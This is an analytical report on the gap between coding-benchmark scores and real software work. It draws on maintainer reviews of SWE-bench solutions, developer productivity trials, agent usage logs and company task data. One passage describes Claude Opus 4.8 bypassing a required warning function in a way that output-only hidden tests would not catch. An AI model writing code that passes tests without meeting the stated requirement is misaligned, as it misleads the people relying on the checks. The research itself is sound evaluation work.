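| Original model | 7.0% | 28.2% |

The rank correlation between these two columns is −0.8. The exact value means little, because there are only five models and their LiveCodeBench scores differ by at most 15 problems out of 341. More importantly, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 27 to 33 points while scores on contest problems barely changed.

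The extra training did not reliably help with other work on Django either, although Django supplies nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All four versions got slightly better at writing whole functions but worse at finishing half-written functions and repairing broken ones.

Some of the gain on SWE-bench Verified may come from learning to operate the agent software. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed tasks because they could not use the software's tools. The choice of software can greatly affect scores. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in their tests, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with different software. Shibaev and colleagues took their SWE-bench scores from developers' reports, so differences in software may also have affected how the models ranked.

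They then trained six models, each on one kind of Django task. All six improved at the task they were trained on, but their scores on other tasks fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. For example, training the 32B model to finish half-written functions raised its score on that task by 14.5 points but lowered its score on repairs by 22.8 points.

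## Expert review of code that passes its tests

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real software projects but grades answers as HumanEval does, by running them against hidden tests. A project's maintainers run tests but also read the code. They may reject a working fix because it is hard to follow, ignores the project's conventions or changes things unrelated to the issue.

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed models' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks as if deciding whether to merge them. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, and one on pytest, a tool for testing Python code. After an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, the models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower when the maintainers graded the solutions than when the tests did.

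### How the maintainers reviewed the code

The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR took solutions by five models from test runs that Epoch AI had done, and the maintainers reviewed 296 of them. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. METR used the 31 failed solutions only for a separate check. In the main analysis, it assumed that maintainers would have rejected every solution that failed the tests.

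The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects from the time of each issue. They accepted each pull request or asked for changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the work had progressed towards being mergeable. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code, though they could sometimes have guessed from its style. They saw several solutions to the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

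The maintainers also reviewed 47 pull requests by human programmers. These were the original fixes for about half the tasks, chosen at random. The projects had merged all of them years earlier.

### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human pull requests. They rarely thought the rest were bad, since on average they rated the human work as 90% of the way to mergeable. But reviewers disagree about the last details, and a model's solution can fall victim to the same disagreement. METR therefore divided each model's result by the human one:

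adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68

A model with a raw merge rate of 34% has an adjusted rate of 50%, which means maintainers accepted its work half as often as human work. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human repairs pass the tests.

The average gap between test scores and merge rates was 34.9 points before the adjustment, which divides the merge rate by 0.68, and 24.2 points after it. If T is the average test score and M is the average raw merge rate, then T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2, so M is about 23% and T is about 58%.

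| | Share of all tasks | Share of solutions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 39% |
| Accepted, after adjustment | 33% | 58% |

According to METR's summary, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. The averages imply 42%.

The adjustment is based on only 47 pull requests, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. With 47 pull requests, the usual 95% range around 68% is about 55% to 81%. Replacing 68% with either end of that range would still leave a large gap, between 16 and 30 points.

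Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the only mistake reviewers make is rejecting good solutions. Suppose they also accept 10% of bad ones. If q is the share of test-passing solutions that are good, then 0.39 = 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q), which gives q = 50% rather than 58%. The adjustment may therefore somewhat overstate the share of good solutions.

### Why maintainers rejected code that passed

Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke another part of the project. The tests missed these errors because they checked too little, as HumanEval's did before EvalPlus added more. The maintainers rejected other solutions for poor code quality, such as being long-winded or not following the project's standards. More tests of the same kind would catch the functional errors but not the poor code quality.

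The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not do what the task required. They accepted only a few more solutions from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but on many issues where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4's only fault was code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

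METR also tried a looser standard, counting a solution as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human pull requests met this standard. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so small objections to nearly finished work do not explain the gap.

Exercise scores might also fall under expert review. In the code-smell study by Paul and colleagues, models' answers to short Java tasks were less tidy than the human answers. METR's maintainers reviewed only repository tasks, so their decisions do not show whether review would widen the gap between exercise and project scores or lower both by a similar amount.

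### Whether merge rates are rising more slowly

Adjusted merge rates rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores did. The standard error of this difference is 5.5 points, so chance could explain it, and METR calls the evidence weak. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores for Sphinx and pytest, but the estimate for scikit-learn was the reverse. The gap between test scores and merge rates was more consistent across projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

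The gap between the share of tasks a model passes and the share maintainers would merge can grow even if the quality of the passing code stays the same. If maintainers would always merge 58% of the solutions that pass the tests, a model that passes 32% of the tasks has a gap of 13 percentage points, and a model that passes 66% has a gap of 28.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model should succeed half the time.

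| Model, in order of release | Solutions that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because SWE-bench gives only broad ranges for how long its tasks take people, such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR trusts the large difference between the last two columns but not the trend in either column.

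Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), a newsletter sent out later that month in reply to the study, drew a stronger conclusion about the trend than METR had. It argued that models did not get better at writing mergeable code during 2025. The last column of the table fits that reading, since the figures for the four 2025 models fall before they rise. But each model's merge rate comes from only 95 tasks, so a rate of 25% has a margin of error of almost nine points either way, and a real improvement of several points could easily go undetected. Its writer also admits to a habit of treating slight upward trends as no trend.

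### One attempt and no discussion

The agents had one attempt and received no feedback from the maintainers. Programmers ordinarily revise their code when a maintainer objects to something, such as a name or a repeated block. Many of the human pull requests had probably been revised this way before they were merged, so the study compares models' first drafts with people's finished work. METR acknowledges this and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. It expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems.

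Discussion also helps reviewers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Roy (2026) surveyed 239 people who had reviewed code and found that they did not treat AI authorship in itself as a reason to reject a pull request. They cared more about whether the pull request was limited in scope, whether its rationale fitted the project, and whether somebody would answer questions and maintain the code. In METR's study, nobody was there to answer questions about an agent's code or maintain it.

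The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on every pull request. METR could not keep these checks working on such old versions of the code. The human repairs had presumably passed the checks at the time, but the agents' solutions had passed only the hidden tests. An agent that could see a failed formatting check could often fix the fault before a maintainer saw it.

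Other features of the study favoured the models. METR removed leftover debugging files from their solutions and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although projects normally require them. However, the maintainers may have recognised some of the human repairs, which would have raised the 68% baseline and lowered the models' adjusted scores.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. SWE-bench Verified scores have risen a lot since then, and the share of passing code that maintainers would accept may have changed too. The study measured the 24.2-point gap on five models from 2024 and 2025 running in one simple agent program, so subtracting it from a current model's score would be a mistake.

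### One valid solution rejected in 27 issues

METR assumed that maintainers would not merge solutions that failed the hidden tests, which makes its merge rates too low if those tests often reject good code. To check this, the maintainers reviewed the 31 failed solutions, which covered 27 issues. They found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's audit, by contrast, found serious faults in 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

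The two figures measure different things, since OpenAI counted unfair tasks and METR counted issues where the tests actually rejected a good solution. Also, the faulty tasks OpenAI describes in most detail come from Pylint, SymPy and Django, which were not in METR's sample.

Even so, the results are hard to reconcile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 66% of METR's 95 tasks. At that rate it would fail 168 of the full 500, and as many as 82 of those failures, almost half, could be on tasks that OpenAI considers faulty. Unless the code for most of those tasks was also wrong, a review of 27 issues should have found more than one valid solution.

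METR's check is too small to be conclusive. One in 27 (3.7%) is compatible with a true share between 0.1% and 19%, and METR did not pick the 31 solutions at random. Reviewers who reject about a third of merged human work would probably also miss some of the valid solutions. At 3.7%, counting wrongly rejected work would add about two points to the average adjusted merge rate, which hardly affects the result. At 19%, it would add about 12 points and halve the gap.

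### A smaller study with a stricter standard

METR had made a similar comparison seven months earlier, with fewer and larger tasks. Its *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two big open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The issues came from METR's trial of AI tools with experienced developers, and each had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March study.

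The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues. Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
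| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

One issue required a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji, which may consist of several codes. The agent's version passed all 26 of the project's test cases. But it did not use an existing counting function in the project, included unnecessary checks on its inputs, and lacked proper tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

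The four attempts that passed would take an estimated average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed to do the work from scratch. An agent that saves two thirds of the time is useful, even though its merge rate is zero. The estimates are guesses by people who did not maintain the projects, and exclude the time spent reading the code and finding the faults.

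Zero out of four is also weak evidence that the true merge rate is zero. A rate as high as 60% could produce that result, so it does not conflict with the 39% in the March study. The two studies also used different standards. In August, METR marked an attempt down for lacking tests or documentation, and both projects are mature and have strict rules about them. In March, the maintainers ignored missing tests.

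Agents have probably improved at writing tests since then. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares pull requests written with and without agents in the same projects and finds no difference in how well the added tests cover the new code. The agents were less likely to update or delete existing tests that a change had affected.

### Maintainers' criteria for 2026 models

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, is the closest thing to a repeat of METR's study with newer models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding as one reason for building it. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down in advance what they would require, instead of reviewing each solution. The first version has 150 tasks, each of which took its author more than 40 hours.

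The requirements go well beyond passing hidden tests. The grading software runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has missed the fault. It also checks whether the agent changed files it had no reason to touch. A language model adapts some tests to the names the agent chose and judges qualities such as readability. Maintainers marked the essential requirements as blockers.

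In one task, the agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the right text, so the code would pass hidden tests that check only the program's output. But the maintainer had made bypassing the function a blocker. If someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line of the warning would go to the new destination.

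Opus 4.8, the best model in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. In October, Cognition scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% on the harder second version. These results suggest that the strongest models of late 2026 still often fall short of what maintainers want on demanding tasks.

FrontierCode scores do not show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because they are weighted marks rather than merge rates, and Cognition has not published a separate score for the hidden tests. There is also no human baseline. In 80% of the tasks in the second version, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found errors in the originals. The merged code might therefore fail some of the requirements too, just as METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human repairs. Cognition also keeps the tasks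 private, so outsiders cannot check how reasonable the blockers are.

### How good a standard merging is

Maintainers can accept code that does not work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to make software faster. It measured the speed and found that 18 of the changes delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so maintainers could not have used those tests to tell whether the change worked.

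Faults can also appear after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and finds that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of the human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. The changes that later needed fixing looked much like the others when they were merged, so stricter review might not have caught them.

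Maintainers' standards can also change, as METR warned. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers before and after their projects started using agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in projects without agents, so agents do not seem to be the cause. If reviewers are becoming more lenient, a repeat of METR's study could find a higher merge rate even if the models' code had not improved. Having the same reviewers judge old and new models' solutions together, along with a fresh set of human ones, would distinguish better code from more lenient reviewing.

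## Trials and records of AI use in real software work

Maintainers who merge an agent's code have judged the finished work, but their decision does not show whether the agent saved time. Suppose a developer could do a job alone in two hours. An agent produces a draft in ten minutes, the developer spends an hour reading and testing it, and corrections take another 70 minutes. The task is complete and the project keeps most of the agent's code, yet the work took 20 minutes longer than it would have without AI. Studies of ordinary software work measure time saved, code kept or tasks completed, and a benchmark score could predict one of these outcomes without predicting the others.

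### A trial on developers' own projects

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure the time developers saved by using AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already worked on. They had contributed to these projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

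Each developer listed bug reports, feature requests and other jobs for the project, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers submitted their work for the project's normal review and reported how long they had spent, including time on changes the reviewer requested.

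Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not affect what counted as a task. Becker and colleagues contrast this design with studies that count lines of code or pull requests. Those counts can rise because AI writes longer code or developers split the same work into smaller pieces.

The trial measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

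Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so a job that took two hours without it would take about 2 hours 23 minutes. The unadjusted averages differed by 34%, but the 19% figure allows for the developers' expectation that the tasks in the AI group would take slightly longer anyway.

Nobody had predicted a slowdown. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest (the correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6), so their mistake was specifically about AI. A programmer's impression that a model saves time is therefore weak evidence that it does.

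Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that, when using AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model, checking its output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the models were unreliable, and the models lacked knowledge that the projects' contributors had never written down. The study included only 16 developers, so the evidence for any one cause is tentative.

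Earlier trials had found large benefits on simpler tasks. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which AI sped people up by 56%. Participants wrote a basic web server that had to pass tests they could see, which is close to a textbook exercise. The Becker and Peng trials also used different people and tools, so the type of task may explain only part of the difference in results.

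### Why a pass rate does not determine time saved

A pass rate is only one of the quantities that determine whether AI saves time. Let T be the time a developer needs without AI, p the chance that an agent's draft is usable, f the time to correct a usable draft, and c the time to write the request, wait and check the result. If an unusable draft is worth nothing, asking the agent saves time on average only when

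c < p × (T − f)

METR's separate test of an agent on 18 issues from this trial gives rough values of 0.38 for p, 26 minutes for f and 78 minutes for T. The right-hand side is then 0.38 × (78 − 26), or about 20 minutes. A maintainer who spent longer than that on requests and checks would lose time on average.

Someone new to the project might need four hours without AI. If corrections still took 26 minutes, that person could spend up to 81 minutes on requests and checks before losing time, although checking unfamiliar code would probably take longer too. AI with the same pass rate can therefore save a newcomer time while slowing an expert down. Similarly, Becker and colleagues found in the trial that AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best.

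### The second trial and the developers who stayed away

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. The 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
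| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both ranges in the second trial include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time. The evidence of a change since the first trial is stronger. If the estimates for the first trial and for the returning developers were independent, they would differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

METR nevertheless considers the new figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

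Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours with or without AI, and four take five hours without it but two hours with it. If all ten enter the trial, AI reduces the average time from 3.2 hours to 2.0, a fall of 37.5%. If the developer keeps the four tasks on which AI helps out of the trial, the measured effect is zero.

Tasks can also drop out of the data after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, the measured average time without AI would be too short. METR therefore thinks AI probably saved more time than the study measured, but it cannot estimate how much more. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers less willing to do tedious work.

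Agents also made it harder to measure the time spent on each task, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. A trial that times each task separately can miss the benefit of working on two at once.

Surveys avoid these problems, but respondents can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in the first trial did. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. Participants put the increase in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

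A newer design compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same script run faster; the script fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

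This pilot addresses the question buyers usually have, which is which of two models helps people more. It cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and it covers only one task, with an easily measured result. The same design, repeated with many pairs of models and many tasks, could test whether the model with the better benchmark score also saves more time.

### How much of an agent's code people keep

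Records of ordinary use cover far more work than trials do, but nobody assigns the tools at random. The largest public source of such records is SWE-chat, which also supplied the requests for RealSWE. Its first release had about 6,000 sessions. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analyse a later version with almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that records their conversations with an agent and tracks which lines of each commit (a saved set of changes) the agent wrote.

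Of all the code that agents produced, 59.4% reached a commit, people deleted 29.8%, the agents overwrote 8.1%, and people rewrote most of the rest. The table divides the sessions by who wrote the committed code. "Mostly agent" means the agent wrote at least 99% of it.

| | Human only | Shared | Mostly agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent's code that reached a commit | not applicable | 55.9% | 65.0% |
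| Median AI cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 min | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| Possible security faults added per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

People kept more of the code in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of it, but a scanning program found more than three times as many possible security faults per line in those sessions. Baumann and colleagues suggest that these users may have got better code or checked it less carefully. Less careful checking is plausible given the security results, though the two kinds of session may also have involved different work.

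The share of code kept is not a pass rate, because developers may delete a temporary script that worked, such as one for inspecting data, or commit code that later turns out to be wrong. The session times do not measure time saved, because they omit the coding that people did before and after a session, and there is no record of how long the work would have taken without AI.

The agents' performance in the same sessions looks different by other measures. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Human raters gave similar scores to a sample of 100 sessions. But in Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about half of all prompts. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

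These figures are compatible, because a session can go wrong several times, be corrected, and still end well. SWE-bench doesn't allow such corrections, so it can understate how useful a model is. A benchmark can also overstate success compared with ordinary use if users have to notice mistakes that hidden tests catch in the benchmark.

Much of the work in SWE-chat is also outside what most coding benchmarks test. People asked the agent to explain existing code in 18.2% of prompts, more often than they asked it to write new code (12.1%) or debug (12.1%). Another common subject was Git, the program that stores a project's history, which 12.6% of prompts concerned.

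The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical. The average success rating of 73.2 could also be too high if people did not record sessions they gave up on. Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero.

The recording method also affects which kinds of sessions a study includes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from another recording tool, SpecStory. SWE-chat's sessions come from agents that people run by typing commands in a terminal. Only 2,588 of the SpecStory sessions did too, and the rest took place in code editors, where people may find it easier to review and change a few lines at a time.

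### Which pull requests reach a maintainer

Committed code may still not reach the main project. In 2025, Li, Zhang and Hassan published AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. In the studies of such pull requests mentioned earlier, maintainers accepted 35–64%.

A merge rate depends on what people do before a maintainer sees the code. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 are good enough to merge. If its user submits them all and the maintainer judges them correctly, the merge rate is 60%. If the user first discards 30 of the 40 bad attempts, the merge rate rises to 60 out of 70, or 86%, even though the agent is no better. METR's merge study avoided this problem by having maintainers review solutions to a fixed set of benchmark tasks.

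Agents may also get different jobs, so one that people use mostly to correct documentation could have a higher merge rate than a better agent that people use for difficult repairs. According to Baumann and colleagues, AIDev does not include the users' prompts or the agents' steps, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent failed at its task or did well at something the project did not want. Merge rates are useful for describing how projects receive agents' work, but they are a poor check on a benchmark's ranking unless the tasks are comparable.

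Epoch AI studied merged pull requests in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged changes that the models estimated would take more than 24 hours to reproduce this way.

Nobody can do 24 hours of unaided work in a working day, so if the estimates are right, AI greatly increased these contributors' output. But a change that would take many hours to reproduce is not necessarily valuable, and the analysis leaves out everything the project rejected. It gives no success rate to compare with a benchmark score.

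### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Company records can include failed attempts as well as merged code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, and the company grouped them by how long each would take a person. The table's figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

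| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work. In October, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs a trained model for its users.

Agents may still have been useful for the other 75% of tasks. An agent that wrote most of the code before a researcher corrected one mistake would not have completed the task unaided, but it might have saved hours. The 25% figure also does not account for the cost of the attempts. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the amount could reach $23,000.

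The rise since March probably reflects better models, but staff may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. They may instead have responded to better agents by giving them harder tasks, in which case the models improved more than the success rates did. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for these changes in task choice, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

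### Hours in METR's tests and hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures look low beside METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025.

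OpenAI's two length bands allow a rough comparison. METR's method assumes that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by a fixed amount each time a task's length doubles. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the bands on this doubling scale, the October log-odds are −0.16 and −0.62. They fall by 0.46 per doubling, so they reach zero, which means a 50% success rate, at

2.8 / 2^(0.16/0.46) ≈ 2.2 hours

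The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the estimated horizon for OpenAI's own work grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's horizon doubled about every 3.6 months. These rates are fairly close, given that two points per month are very little data, but METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours estimated for OpenAI's work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a larger discrepancy. Naam finds that the estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. The estimates are extrapolations from models' scores on other benchmarks, not METR measurements. Naam concludes that real work is much messier than the tests suggest.

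Errors in METR's human times could explain some of the difference. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 gives about 12 hours, which is still more than five times the figure from OpenAI's data.

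The tasks and the rules also differ. METR's longest horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, while a researcher's request may depend on a company's code and on decisions that nobody has written down. A researcher may also step in before an agent has finished, ending an unaided attempt that might have succeeded. The two hours in OpenAI's data may be the time needed by somebody who knows the code, and an outsider could need a day for the same task. Missing context would limit an agent in any company, but early interruptions would make OpenAI's agents look worse than they are.

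A time horizon is measured by how long a person would need for a task, not by how long an agent will work alone. Baumann and colleagues note that even very long Claude Code turns in SWE-chat lasted about 55 minutes, far below an earlier METR estimate of 12 hours. The 55 minutes is the agent's running time and the 12 hours is a person's working time, so an agent that finished a 12-hour job in 55 minutes would fit both figures.

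### Work that no test can check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is a project in which agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. Reviewers have to judge whether a paper's question was worth asking and whether its conclusions follow, whereas hidden tests can check a bug repair.

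METR's new tests support part of this argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and works best where a program can check those results automatically, as it can for much coding and mathematics.

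It is less clear that the gap is growing. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score. The gap could still widen if they improved faster at checkable work, but no common scale covers both kinds of work. A horizon that rises from one hour to 27 cannot be compared directly with a set of evaluations that METR's staff found useless. The reviewers' rejections show that the agents' papers were not good enough, but a single round of reviews cannot show a trend. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models, which would provide better evidence.

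OpenAI's agents did worst at writing code that serves models, even though tests can check much of what such code does, including its output and speed. Success therefore depends on more than whether an answer can be checked. The code's dependence on a large existing system may matter more here, as it did for the functions in CoderEval that needed other parts of their projects.
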